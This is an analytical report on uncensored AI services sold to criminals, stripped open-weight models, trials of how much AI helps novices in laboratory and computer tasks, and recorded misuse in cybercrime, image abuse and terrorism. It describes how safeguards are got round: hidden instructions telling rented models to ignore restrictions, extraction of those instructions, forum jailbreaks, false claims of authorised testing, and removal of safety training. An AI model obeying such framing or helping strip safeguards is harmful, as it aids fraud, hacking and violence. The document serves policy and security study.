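The seller of Luciferus advertises on a hacking forum, where the security company Sophos found the service on 24 August 2026. Markovic (2026) reports in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* that the seller claims to run a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. Sophos could not confirm this and suspects, with low confidence, that the model is a version of Alibaba's Qwen. The forum advertisement lists plans at $35, $55 and $75 a month, while the service's website lists differently named plans at $22, $34.75 and $47.14. Markovic mentions no identity checks.

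Sophos asked the cheapest version of Luciferus for a simple program to control someone else's computer remotely. It returned source code and an explanation in Russian. Sophos did not run the code, so the test shows that the service answers openly malicious requests, but not whether the code works.

Kriminal.ai is even easier to find. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) notes that it appears in Google's search results. It offers a limited free plan and four paid plans at $12.99 to $99 a month, the cheapest of which includes about 200 messages. It takes cryptocurrency through a payment company that does not check customers' identities.

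*How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, by the security company ThreatDown, reports that the chatbot Kriminal runs on other companies' models. The website's code lists xAI's Grok as the main model, along with others from Mistral, Meta and Anthropic, although Kriminal's operators deny that it is a jailbreak of someone else's model. ThreatDown also got the chatbot to reveal the hidden instructions that tell the rented models to ignore their restrictions. The chatbot identified itself as Grok 4, but the code lists versions of Grok 3, so its account of which version it uses is unreliable. ThreatDown did not publish a measure of how often Kriminal answers harmful requests.

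According to Kriminal's website, the service has more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, or about eight messages per user. If the figures are real, most users have barely tried it.

Other sellers work in a similar way. ThreatDown found that criminal AI services mostly repackage or resell legitimate models, and The Record describes later variants of WormGPT that used Grok and Mistral's open model Mixtral. Stripped models are free to download, and ThreatDown counted 6,644 of them on Hugging Face in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE. Kriminal's operators could have used one, but they pay xAI for answers instead, presumably because Grok gives better ones or because running a large open model would cost more.

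### From open release to hosted service

Few services have both a known model and known dates. Kriminal is not in the table because its main model is closed.

| Service | Model underneath | Model public | Service available | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT | GPT-J, reportedly | By March 2022 | July 2023 | At least 16 months |
| FreedomGPT | Stripped Llama 2 | 18 July 2023 | By October 2023 | At most three and a half months |
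| Luciferus | Possibly Qwen, version unknown | Unknown | By 24 August 2026 | Unknown |
| Abliteration.ai | Stripped GLM-5.3 | About 28 August 2026 | 31 August 2026 | About three days |

The release date for GLM-5.3's weights is an estimate. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August and promised the weights within two weeks, according to Business Standard's *China's Z.ai to rival Anthropic, OpenAI in coding with new AI model*. ilSoftware.it reports that the weights arrived after about two weeks of safety tests and hardening. Even if Z.ai had published them on the day of the announcement, Abliteration.ai would have taken only 17 days.

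WormGPT's 16-month delay is a poor guide to how long the work takes. GPT-J had no safety training to remove, and hardly anyone was selling chatbots to criminals before 2023, so most of the delay was the time before such a market existed. FreedomGPT's figure is an upper limit because Lin and colleagues recorded which model the service was using when they examined it, but not when it had started using that model.

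Operators can also save time by using models that other people have already stripped. SC Media reports that Cato Networks, a security company, traced part of a criminal service called Nytheon AI to a stripped version of Llama 3.2 on Hugging Face. The stripped model's producer had made it for writing fiction and role play.

Three days is much shorter than the two to eight months that home users may have to wait for a small model to match the best open one. Nearly all of the time between a closed model gaining a new ability and Abliteration.ai's paying customers getting a stripped equivalent passed before Z.ai published GLM-5.3. This is a single case, though, involving a company that specialises in stripping models and a model that had attracted a lot of attention. Operators may take longer to offer less popular models or never offer them, and a beginner may not hear of a service until long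 after its launch.

A website also doesn't supply everything a long task requires. Kriminal lets customers run code in the browser and connect the service to programming assistants, which brings it closer to the tools researchers use in simulated attacks. But setting up such an assistant takes some skill, and a long attempt could use up the 200 messages in the cheapest paid plan.

### What customers risk

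A customer of a hosted service has to trust the operator with every request, while someone who runs a model at home leaves no record with an operator. Lin and colleagues cite a 404 Media report that hacked data from the role-play service with 14,000 users included prompts describing child sexual abuse. If the operator rents a closed model, requests also pass through the systems of the model's developer.

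Payments also leave records. Lin and colleagues could add up WormGPT's income because Bitcoin and Ethereum transactions are public. The records show wallets without names, and a payment company that does not check identities makes it harder to link a wallet to a person. But a customer who bought the cryptocurrency from an exchange that recorded their name may still be traceable.

Investigators and suppliers can also act against an operator. WormGPT's creator announced its closure in 2023 and blamed media attention, yet its sales website was still online in June 2024. According to ThreatDown, services like Kriminal are hard to shut down because the hosting company sees only traffic, the payment company only a payment and the model developer only requests. xAI's rules ban both jailbreaking Grok and reselling its answers, but SiliconANGLE reports that xAI has not said publicly whether it has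 acted against the accounts behind Kriminal. If it did, the operators could switch to an open model on rented machines, which xAI could not block.

Fraud by sellers may be the most common problem. Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* describes how FraudGPT's seller cheated several buyers, and reports that many criminals turned to jailbreaking ordinary chatbots because sellers were unreliable and uncensored models needed a lot of computing power. Rapid7, another security company, found in 2026 that many services were short-lived, deceptive or just old products under new names, although sellers now offered subscriptions and customer support. Beginners are the least able to recognise a fraud, but at $12.99 or $22 a month they can afford to be cheated once or twice before they find a service that works.

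These risks probably matter more to someone planning a serious attack than to a petty fraudster, because police are more likely to investigate and could use the operator's records as evidence. A cautious beginner can avoid them by running a model at home, but that model will be much less capable. An openly operating company such as Abliteration.ai is less likely to defraud its customers because it has a reputation to protect, but it is easier for the authorities to find and question.

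### The case for selling models that do not refuse

Operators argue that defenders need these models. Abliteration.ai's co-founder, Devon, says that security teams must be able to imitate attackers to work as fast as possible. Complaints about ordinary models have some basis. Gizmodo reports that when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, many customers objected that it refused harmless requests about cybersecurity and biology. SC Media reports that some security companies find stripped models useful for testing defences, while others prefer to retrain existing models themselves.

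Sellers with a worse reputation make a similar argument. The creator of Xanthorox, a chatbot that can supposedly write malware, presents it as a tool for ethical hacking and security research. Trend Micro's *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox* notes that he threatens to ban customers who create malware or phishing campaigns. He also publishes detailed instructions and video tutorials, which are as useful to a beginner with bad intentions as to a security student.

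Critics reply that these services are open to everyone, not only to defenders. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compares stripped models to sociopaths and predicts that people will use them to cause harm. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, finds it alarming that companies in the United States can sell dangerous capabilities without regulation. Hadley, in *Guardrails Under Test*, wants legal obligations to extend to companies that host models. Z.ai's licence already requires some hosting companies to pass a safety review, but only if their revenue exceeds a threshold, which a start-up may not reach.

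Defenders have a weaker case for using a stripped version of GLM-5.3, because the official version already helps with simulated attacks and a professional with a suitable testing environment could use it for much of this work. Stripping helps people who simply type a harmful request more. Some of them are security staff with little time, but unskilled offenders ask in the same way. Identity checks would preserve most of the benefit to defenders, since a legitimate security company has little reason to hide who it is.

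## Trials of what unskilled people achieve with AI help

Websites have made stripped models easy to access, but a model that answers every question may still not get a beginner through a harmful task. Finding out requires experiments in which people attempt the whole task, because refusal rates and prices don't measure whether they can complete it. The trials published in 2025 and 2026 only partly answer the question.

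### The experiment that would decide the question

An ideal trial would randomly assign beginners to four groups and score each person on a complete task rather than on separate questions. Everyone could use the internet, and the first group would have nothing else. The second group would also get the files of an open-weight model with its safety training intact, and would have to get it running themselves. The third would get the files of a stripped version of the same model, and the fourth would get that stripped version in an app that works like an ordinary chat window.

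| Groups compared | What differs | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only and intact model | Having a model at all | What the model adds despite its refusals |
| Intact files and stripped files | Refusals | What removing the refusals adds |
| Stripped files and stripped app | The interface | What ease of use adds |
| Internet only and stripped app | All of these | The most a beginner can gain from the current model |

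If people using the stripped model in an app did no better than people with only the internet, the model's ability would be the limit, and easier access to it would change little. If they did much better, but people with the intact model or just the stripped model's files did not, ease of use would be the limit. An extra group using a stronger model in the same app would show how much a more capable release would add.

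The intact and stripped models have to come in the same form, because otherwise a difference in results could reflect how convenient each model is to use rather than the effect of refusals. Participants should also be free to reword a refused request, since real users do.

Nobody appears to have run a trial comparing beginners who use an intact model with beginners who use one that doesn't refuse. One difficulty is that researchers cannot let beginners make a weapon, so they use harmless tasks that need similar skills. An intact model will usually help with these tasks, so the two groups' results would barely differ. Researchers could solve this by training a model to refuse the harmless task as if it were dangerous.

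The other difficulty is that trials need many participants. In the largest laboratory trial so far, 6.6 percent of beginners succeeded without a model. By the standard sample-size formula, a trial would need about 320 people per group, or nearly 1,300 for four groups, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. The laboratory trial had 153 participants and cost $1.9 million, according to a co-author's post for METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models. Most of that cost was fixed, and finding good staff was harder than finding money.

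### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes that trial. In the summer of 2025, people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers assigned 76 of them to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The five tasks used low-risk materials and stood in for parts of the work of building a virus. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

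The main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2 percent), and five of the 76 without models did (6.6 percent). The trial therefore gives no evidence that models helped people finish, and only weak evidence that they did not. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with models and 19 percent without. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

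*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives success rates for all five tasks. People with AI models did better on four of them. The widest gap was in growing human cells, where 69 percent succeeded with models and 55 percent without. People with models did slightly worse at assembling pieces of DNA, where 16 percent succeeded, compared with 18 percent of those without.

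After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that access to AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI access may have cut the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it, though a gain is more likely than a loss. This estimate deserves less trust than the measure the researchers chose in advance, but it fits another of their findings, that people with AI access had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 stages tracked.

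The models ran without the companies' safety classifiers. Hong and colleagues do not mention also removing the trained refusals, so the models were probably much like an open-weight model with its safety training intact. No group in the trial used a stripped model, so the trial doesn't measure what stripping would have added.

That gap may matter little for these tasks, which were ordinary laboratory work. Hong and colleagues attribute the weak result to wrong answers and to participants' difficulty in getting good ones, not to refusals. In effect, participants had an easy interface to models that did not refuse, and about 95 percent of participants still did not finish. For laboratory work, this supports the view that ability is the limit, if "ability" means what the model and a beginner can do together. The trial did not measure how often the same models would have refused a dangerous version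 of the work.

The participants were also better prepared than the unskilled actor considered here. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. All received four hours of training in using language models, and none had to obtain equipment or materials. Someone without these advantages would probably finish less often, with or without a model.

### Smaller and narrower trials

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, none with laboratory experience, attempted a common three-day experiment with bacteria. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 model completed it at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this favourable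 to it would still occur by chance about one time in four. Staff helped participants who got stuck. The researchers call the study a pilot, and it can't show whether the model helps. They do not report removing the model's refusals, and the task was harmless anyway.

Results are much stronger for biology problems that people can solve at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices eight sets of difficult problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some worked with only the internet and others with several leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ten had no scientific background, and the other 47 had studied science or engineering and could program.

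Accuracy was about 5 percent without models and just over 17 percent with them. The fourfold gain mentioned earlier comes from this trial. It is an odds ratio of 4.16 (interval 2.63 to 6.87), which is somewhat larger than the ratio of the two percentages. On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with models did better than experts who had only the internet.

Zhang and colleagues left the models' safeguards in place, and 89.6 percent of the participants with models gave no indication of difficulty getting past them. The paper's abstract describes participants as reporting little difficulty, which is a stronger claim, since someone who meets a refusal and rewords the question may never mention it. Some participants had tested language models before, and a few were expert red teamers, who look for weaknesses in such systems, so ordinary beginners may find refusals harder to get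 around.

This result partly supports the view that ease of use is the limit, because it shows that the models of 2025 already held knowledge that beginners could use. It also partly weakens that view, because participants got most of that benefit without a stripped model. The problems were also more like exam questions than openly malicious requests, which a model would be more likely to refuse.

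Participants with models had no advantage on one set of problems, for which Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the main scientific paper on the subject. Those with models scored 53 percent, and those without scored 58 percent. Models may therefore help partly by finding the right source. This explanation is uncertain because some refusals and a missing section of the instructions also affected this set.

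AISI found a similar gain in written planning. Non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory procedure as people using only the internet. AISI also reports that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link between use and success in their cell-growing task. Many of their participants completed that task without a model, so success with a model's help is not in itself evidence of uplift.

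Evidence from cyber security is thinner. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) follows a novice who used an AI system in security competitions and had no experience of penetration testing, the authorised probing of computer systems for weaknesses. It reports signs that the system made it easier to get started and sped up progress. But it compares the novice's progress with that of people who attempted a national competition, who may differ from the novice in much more than access to AI. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026), which uses data from a competition where entrants worked with language models, describes the size of the benefit as still unclear. Both studies are mainly about learning and how people and AI divide the work, so they do little to separate the effects of refusals from those of ability.

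| Trial | People | Models | Safeguards | With models and without | Which answer it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Leading closed models of mid-2025 | Classifiers off, no removal of refusals reported | 5.2% and 6.6% finished the core tasks | Ability, for laboratory work |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 | OpenAI's o1 | No removal of refusals reported | 3 of 5 and 1 of 5 finished at first attempt | Neither, because it is too small |
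| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Leading closed models of 2025 | In place | About 17% and 5% accuracy | Ability was not the limit, but refusals seldom were either |

### Why a model's score is not a beginner's result

Leading models had already outscored human experts on many biology tests when Hong and colleagues began their trial, but the participants gained little from AI help. Zhang and colleagues directly measured part of this gap between what models can do alone and what people achieve with them. On one set of molecular biology problems, models alone scored 49 percent, while people using models scored 25 percent. Many participants would have done better by submitting the model's answer. On a set of more open-ended questions, however, people using models scored 28 percent and the best model alone scored 21 percent.

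This is partly because beginners have to choose what to ask. Experts write most test questions, and they use the correct terms and include the facts that matter. A beginner in the laboratory may not know which detail has gone wrong or that a photograph would help. Hong and colleagues found that 40 percent of the participants with models never uploaded an image.

Beginners also have trouble spotting the models' errors. In the DNA assembly task, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. People with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than people without them, but were no quicker to request the right ones. In the computer-based trial, most participants with models tried to check the answers, but when they felt completely certain of an answer, they were right only about 45 percent of the time.

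Physical skill is even harder to teach through text. Participants in both groups of Hong and colleagues' study named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, probably because a video shows what healthy cells look like and how to handle them. While preparing the Los Alamos study, Romero-Severson and colleagues tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, but it repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, still lists hands-on skill as a significant barrier for non-experts.

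Persistence also matters, because a laboratory project takes weeks rather than the minutes needed to answer a test question. Of the 153 participants in Hong and colleagues' study, 25 left early or missed too many sessions, although all received hourly pay and could earn a bonus for finishing. A person planning harm may be more determined, but would have to work in secret and replace any spoiled materials.

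These losses complicate the choice between the two answers. If a model has the right information and the beginner fails to get it, a stronger model is one remedy and a better app is another. The app could ask for a photograph at the right moment or check a list of materials before the user orders them. The co-author who wrote for METR warns that trials may underestimate real uplift because people learn slowly how to use a model and other developers may need months to build good tools on it. Better interfaces could therefore increase misuse without any new model, even where refusals were never the obstacle.

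### When the model carries out the steps

Agents are models that use software tools to do the work themselves, which leaves a beginner much less to do in a computer task. The user states a goal, and the agent chooses the commands, reads the error messages and tries again, so the user doesn't have to know what to ask next or keep going through dozens of failures. Computer tasks also don't require physical skill. In AISI's tests, the best agents completed less than 5 percent of software tasks that take a person an hour in late 2023 and more than 40 percent by mid-2025. Later models have done much better still.

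An agent's score on a complete computer task is therefore a much better guide to what a beginner could achieve than a chatbot's score on a biology test. This makes the simulated network attacks described earlier more informative about unskilled attackers than the lack of human trials would suggest. They still don't directly measure what a beginner could do, because a beginner has to install the agent, pay for long runs, choose a target and recognise when the agent wrongly reports success.

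When an agent can complete the whole attack, a beginner mostly just has to get access to it and set it up. This suggests that ease of use is what limits beginners, but only for attacks that open models can already finish. For harder attacks, the limit is the agent's ability, however simple the app is.

According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, the tools around a model can also enable help that the model on its own would restrict. One plausible reason is that the individual steps of a job often look harmless, as with the cyberattacks discussed earlier. If tools often have this effect, a model with its safety training intact could, in a good agent, be nearly as useful to a beginner as a stripped one.

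In laboratory work, an agent can do only the computer work. That could still help, because it includes choosing DNA sequences and materials, which the models of 2025 often misled Hong and colleagues' participants about. Someone must still handle the cells, although robots can do some of this. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* describes how OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks had a model design experiments, run them in an automated laboratory and revise them. An unskilled person doesn't own such a laboratory, and a company that does can check what customers ask it to make. For now, the objection that a model's score overstates what a beginner can achieve remains strong in biology.

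### How quickly the results go out of date

None of the laboratory trials used a model released in 2026. Four new leading models came out while Hong and colleagues were running their trial, and participants had OpenAI's GPT-5 for only the last two weeks. If beginners gained from a model in 2025, they can gain at least as much from a better one now. But a finding that models barely helped may no longer hold, because newer models are better and people gain practice in using them.

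By early 2026, open-weight models had probably reached the general level of the closed models that Hong and colleagues tested, judging by how far open models usually lag behind closed ones. The trial's result is therefore a reasonable guide to what a beginner could have done in a laboratory with an open model at that time. It probably understates what a beginner could do with the stronger open models released since then, though nobody has measured by how much.

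Only a much larger effect in a later trial would change expert opinion about the danger. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought an outbreak caused by people would be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. That uplift is nearly twice the upper end of the interval that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical task.

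The co-author who wrote for METR proposes running such trials about every six months, alongside the quicker tests that companies can run before each release. He accepts that this works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards when a trial finds a problem. A developer cannot do that after publishing the weights, so a trial of an open model would have to come before its release. A team of four spent more than a year on the first large trial, while AI companies typically plan to release a model within a few days to a few weeks of finishing its training.

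## What recorded misuse shows about the limiting factor

Recorded crimes show what people did with the models they could get, whereas trials show what beginners can do with harmless tasks under supervision. Misuse may be limited by how easy the models are to use or by how capable they are. If ease of use is the limit, misuse should rise when a simple tool that does not refuse appears, even if capable models have existed for some time. If capability is the limit, misuse should rise soon after a stronger model comes out. Four facts about each case help to distinguish these explanations: what the offender could already do, which model and interface they used, whether the model refused, and how long it had been available. Published accounts rarely give all four. Most describe the offender's skill, but few mention refusals or name the version of the model.

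### Sexual images of real people

Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model that turns written descriptions into images, came out in August 2022. Its filter for sexual images was a separate program that anyone running their own copy could leave out. Safeguards therefore hardly delayed people with modest technical skill. Everyone else needed somebody to build a simpler tool or make the images for them.

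By the second quarter of 2023, someone was selling AI-generated nude pictures on a cybercrime forum. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) reproduces an advert in which the seller claimed to have built, with three partners, an AI that could produce a nude picture of any woman. One picture cost $1 and 90 cost $75. The buyer presumably needed only a photograph and a way to pay. The advert appeared between seven and ten months after Stable Diffusion was released, but it does not name the underlying model.

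People do not usually pay for something they can easily do themselves, so the advert suggests that making these pictures was possible before it was easy. Hughes and colleagues similarly think that safeguards had created at least some skill barrier, and they propose tracking the price of these pictures to measure how well safeguards work. But at $1 a picture, the barrier was already low for anyone who found the seller.

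The next change came from a closed model. In early 2026, users of the social network X made sexualised images of real people with its built-in chatbot, Grok, and the controversy led to calls to ban the platform. By then, such images had been on sale for about two and a half years, and websites that make them had spread. The most obvious difference was that a tool with few restrictions had reached a very large number of people who had never looked for one. The models had also improved, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of easier access.

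Forum discussions also fit this explanation better than the rival one. Hughes and colleagues found that the number of threads about AI image generation stayed fairly steady as new models came out, apart from a small burst around the release of Google's Gemini 1.5. If members had been waiting for better models, each important release should have led to more threads. However, the threads covered images of every kind, and people can use a tool without discussing it.

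Ease of use therefore looks like the main limit on sexual image abuse, but the timeline has only a few dated points. Neither the advert nor the Grok episode comes with a count of customers or victims, so they show when access became easier but not how quickly harm grew. Image abuse is also unusually simple, because the offender can judge the result at a glance and a single picture is enough to harm someone. A cyberattack takes many steps, any of which can fail.

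Committed offenders did not wait for easy tools. Research from Anglia Ruskin University, which Hughes and colleagues cite, found that communities producing child sexual abuse material retrain models themselves, partly to get round restrictions.

### Beginners who used closed services for cybercrime

Several of the best-documented cases of cybercrime by people with little skill involve ordinary closed AI services. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes someone in Britain who had been selling ransomware packages since at least January 2025 for $400 to $1,200 each. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files until they pay. Without help from Anthropic's model, Claude, the seller appeared unable to write the encryption or the features that hide the program from security software. Anthropic banned the account, and its description of the case does not mention Claude refusing any requests.

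The seller may not have needed Claude. Criminals were renting out ready-made ransomware long before chatbots could write any, so a beginner could have entered the trade another way. Anthropic describes the product and its adverts but no victims, so its account doesn't show how much damage the seller's customers did.

North Korean workers who obtained remote programming jobs under false identities seem to have depended on Claude even more. Anthropic found that they apparently could not write code or communicate professionally in English without it, yet they passed interviews and kept their jobs. Earlier recruits had needed years of training. About 80 percent of their use of Claude was consistent with active employment. Refusals were largely irrelevant because a request to correct a web page or explain a colleague's message is harmless on its own. A stripped model would have given these workers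 more privacy but little extra help.

Another offender used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to steal data and threaten to publish it. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, and some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. The offender's standing instructions to the agent falsely described the work as authorised security testing. Anthropic calls the operation sophisticated, so it is better evidence that one person can now do the work of a team than that a beginner can do such work.

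A campaign investigated by Amazon shows the limits of attackers' ability more clearly. According to AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a Russian-speaking person or small group broke into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The attackers had low to medium technical skill and used at least two commercial AI services. They got in through login pages that the firewalls' owners had left open to the internet and protected with weak passwords, without exploiting any flaw in the firewalls themselves. Amazon published its account on 20 February, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Cyber Threat Actor Uses GenAI to Compromise Fortinet Firewalls* (2026).

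The attackers used AI to write their tools and plan each stage. They once gave a service the complete layout of a victim's network, including stolen passwords, and asked for a plan to get further into it. AWS does not report whether either service refused any requests. If either did, the refusals did not stop the attackers from assembling a collection of tools that would normally suggest a well-resourced development team.

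The same attackers mostly failed against anything harder. They could not adapt when conditions differed from the AI's plan or repair an exploit that did not work. When they met a patched or well-configured system, they moved on to an easier one. Commercial models were therefore already capable enough and easy enough to use for attacks on weakly protected networks. Against better-protected networks, the attackers and their models together were not capable enough, and removing those models' refusals would probably not have changed that.

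Individual cases may be unusual, but Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account for risk, based on the person's threat profile, what the model contributed and the actual or possible impact. Technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the score (0.28, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Less skilled people were therefore using Claude for some of the same worrying purposes as experts.

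Most of the accounts used Claude for preparation. Some 69 percent sought help developing tools, mainly malware, but only 6.5 percent used Claude to move from one computer to another inside a network they had entered. The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33 to 56 percent between the first and second halves of the year, though Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of this rise. The score measures how concerning the activity was, not whether an attack succeeded.

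Four-fifths of these accounts used Claude Code. An agent improves both ability and ease of use, so the cases can't show which mattered more. They count against the idea that a lack of stripped models was limiting misuse, since hundreds of people misused a closed model that still had its safety training.

### What members of cybercrime forums complain about

Far fewer people seem to have benefited much from stripped models, at least among those who discuss cybercrime in public. Hughes and colleagues searched more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels and found 97,895 AI-related threads started between November 2022 and December 2025. They read 3,203 of these closely, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions. A later sample extended the study to 10 July 2026.

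Members showed plenty of interest in "Dark AI", the forums' term for chatbots that sellers advertise as having no restrictions. But in their discussions they mostly asked for free access, speculated about the future, and expressed excitement that a chatbot would talk about illegal subjects at all. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence of beginners using these products successfully to learn or to build working tools. Reviewers often complained that the chatbots could not write usable code without an expert's guidance. Interest declined from early 2024.

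Many members instead turned to getting round the refusals of mainstream models. This became frustrating after late 2024 because a working method usually lasted only a few days or a week. Some then shared methods for open models that they ran on their own machines. These methods keep working because no developer can update the model. Members complained that these models were much less capable, slower and demanding on hardware.

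Those complaints support both answers, because poor quality is a problem of ability and the need for expensive hardware is a problem of ease. Until 2026, a forum member often had to choose between a capable model that refused and a weaker one that complied. This would explain why Hughes and colleagues found that Dark AI gave beginners little help, but also concluded that safeguards on mainstream models made large-scale misuse harder.

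Beginners also have reason not to wait for AI, because forums already supply scripts, stolen data and instructions, and sellers rent out complete criminal services. A person who can run a ready-made program gains little from a model that writes a less reliable version. Experienced programmers saved time with ordinary chatbots, but they could recognise and correct bad code. Forum members told beginners that without some knowledge of programming, they would not know which part had broken or even what to ask.

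Many members adopted Claude for programming from January 2026, as ordinary software companies did. Beginners still complained that they could not get useful results. People who did complete a project with AI often found that they could not make money from it because everyone else had the same tools, so the limiting factor for them was competition rather than the model's ability or ease of use.

Fraud shows the same pattern. Members used language models to fill websites with text for advertising income, write e-books and keep up conversations in romance scams. Models had been able to write such text since 2023, and few of the requests needed a model without safeguards. Running the schemes still took considerable work, and a stripped model solves none of the problems operators faced. They had to avoid detection by social networks, manage many accounts and find victims, and some reported that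 potential victims had become more suspicious or preferred to talk to a chatbot openly.

The forum study seems to conflict with Anthropic's and Amazon's cases, partly because it describes what is typical, whereas a security company reports the cases that stand out. Hughes and colleagues warn that such companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend. The attackers in Amazon's case were also not complete beginners, since they could already run standard hacking tools.

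The study covers forums that anyone can join but leaves out private groups, and some activity may have moved to Telegram or Discord. People who find a profitable method also have good reason to keep it secret. Hughes and colleagues reply that a really useful method would normally create a visible trade in tools and tutorials, as earlier ones did. This is persuasive for widely used methods, but less so for one that a few people have kept to themselves.

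It also came too early to judge the strongest open models, since Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, only weeks before the data end. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that members of Russian-language forums were soon discussing how easily they could get round its refusals, sometimes just by claiming to be protecting their own company. Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint told Axios that much of the AI-generated malware then circulating was not very good, and that users' skill had not caught up with their ambitions. GLM-5.2 may mean that users no longer have to choose between a capable model and a compliant one but still need skill.

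### Terrorism

Tech Against Terrorism tracks cases in which people used AI as an operational assistant. Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention organisation, says the tracker covers public cases of terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. The tracker lists more than 30 cases, which involve at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. Hadley, quoted in WaterISAC's *CTC Sentinel* (2026), describes them as real plots or attacks.

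These totals show that extremists use AI, and that they use many different tools instead of one specialised product. The totals do not separate closed services from open or stripped models, or measure how often a tool refused. A link between AI use and a death also does not establish that AI made the attack possible or more deadly, because the offender might have found the same information elsewhere or acted without it.

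Misuse of a chatbot may involve little technical help, as one British case shows. Police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail at Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, after he had discussed his plan to kill the Queen with a companion chatbot. He didn't need instructions that only an advanced model could give. If the chatbot contributed anything, it was encouragement, which tests of a model's technical knowledge do not measure.

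GNET cites research indicating that the terrorist groups Islamic State and Boko Haram have also promoted AI to their followers for propaganda, planning attacks, designing explosives and solving problems with weapons. This is evidence that the groups are interested in AI, but not much evidence about whether anyone succeeded in using it for these purposes.

The sceptics mentioned earlier think AI has only made misuse more efficient in these cases. People could already translate propaganda and research targets, and AI can help them do both faster. Al-Qaeda spent years and a lot of money on chemical and biological weapons but never showed a serious operational capability, and a lack of written instructions was probably not the main reason.

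Hadley accepts most of this argument but replies that efficiency matters more than it seems. For someone radicalising alone, many small pieces of help can add up over a long conversation, and so can the feeling that somebody takes the plan seriously. He adds that prosecutions reflect conduct from months or years earlier, so the tracker provides little evidence about the models of 2026.

He points out that stripped models are the kind of cheap, simple tool terrorists prefer. That is a good reason to expect terrorists to use them, but the tracker's totals do not show that they already do. Tech Against Terrorism's own tests suggest why many offenders may not need stripped models. The models tested complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about avoiding detection, planning and autonomous operations, but refused about 80 percent of requests about explosives. Stripping would therefore increase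 compliance most for explosives, where a beginner is also most likely to need practical skill and a mistake is most dangerous to them.

### What investigators can and cannot see

Closed services account for most of these cases partly because the companies that run them can look for misuse. Anthropic, for example, can examine what people do with Claude but has no comparable view of someone running a stripped model at home. A victim may never learn that AI played a part in an attack, let alone which model the attacker used.

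Even a large difference in the number of recorded cases could therefore be misleading. Suppose 1,000 offenders use closed services and 1,000 use private copies, and investigators identify one in ten of the first group but one in 200 of the second. They would record 100 cases with closed services and five with private copies, although both kinds of misuse were equally common. These detection rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

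Closed providers do not detect all misuse either. Anthropic reports that a Chinese attacker used Claude throughout a nine-month campaign against Vietnamese organisations. The company found the attacker by manually searching for suspicious activity. In another case, its automated checks banned two of four accounts linked to a North Korean group before anyone had sent a request, and the group abandoned the other two.

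Saxe, who writes about AI and security, argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers' visibility to model providers was an important limit on misuse. Attackers could often persuade closed models to help, he says, but they risked exposing their methods and targets in the provider's records. In his view, GLM-5.2 mattered because it was the first open model that could carry out long tasks well enough for attackers to work in private. He expected an underground market to grow around hosting such models.

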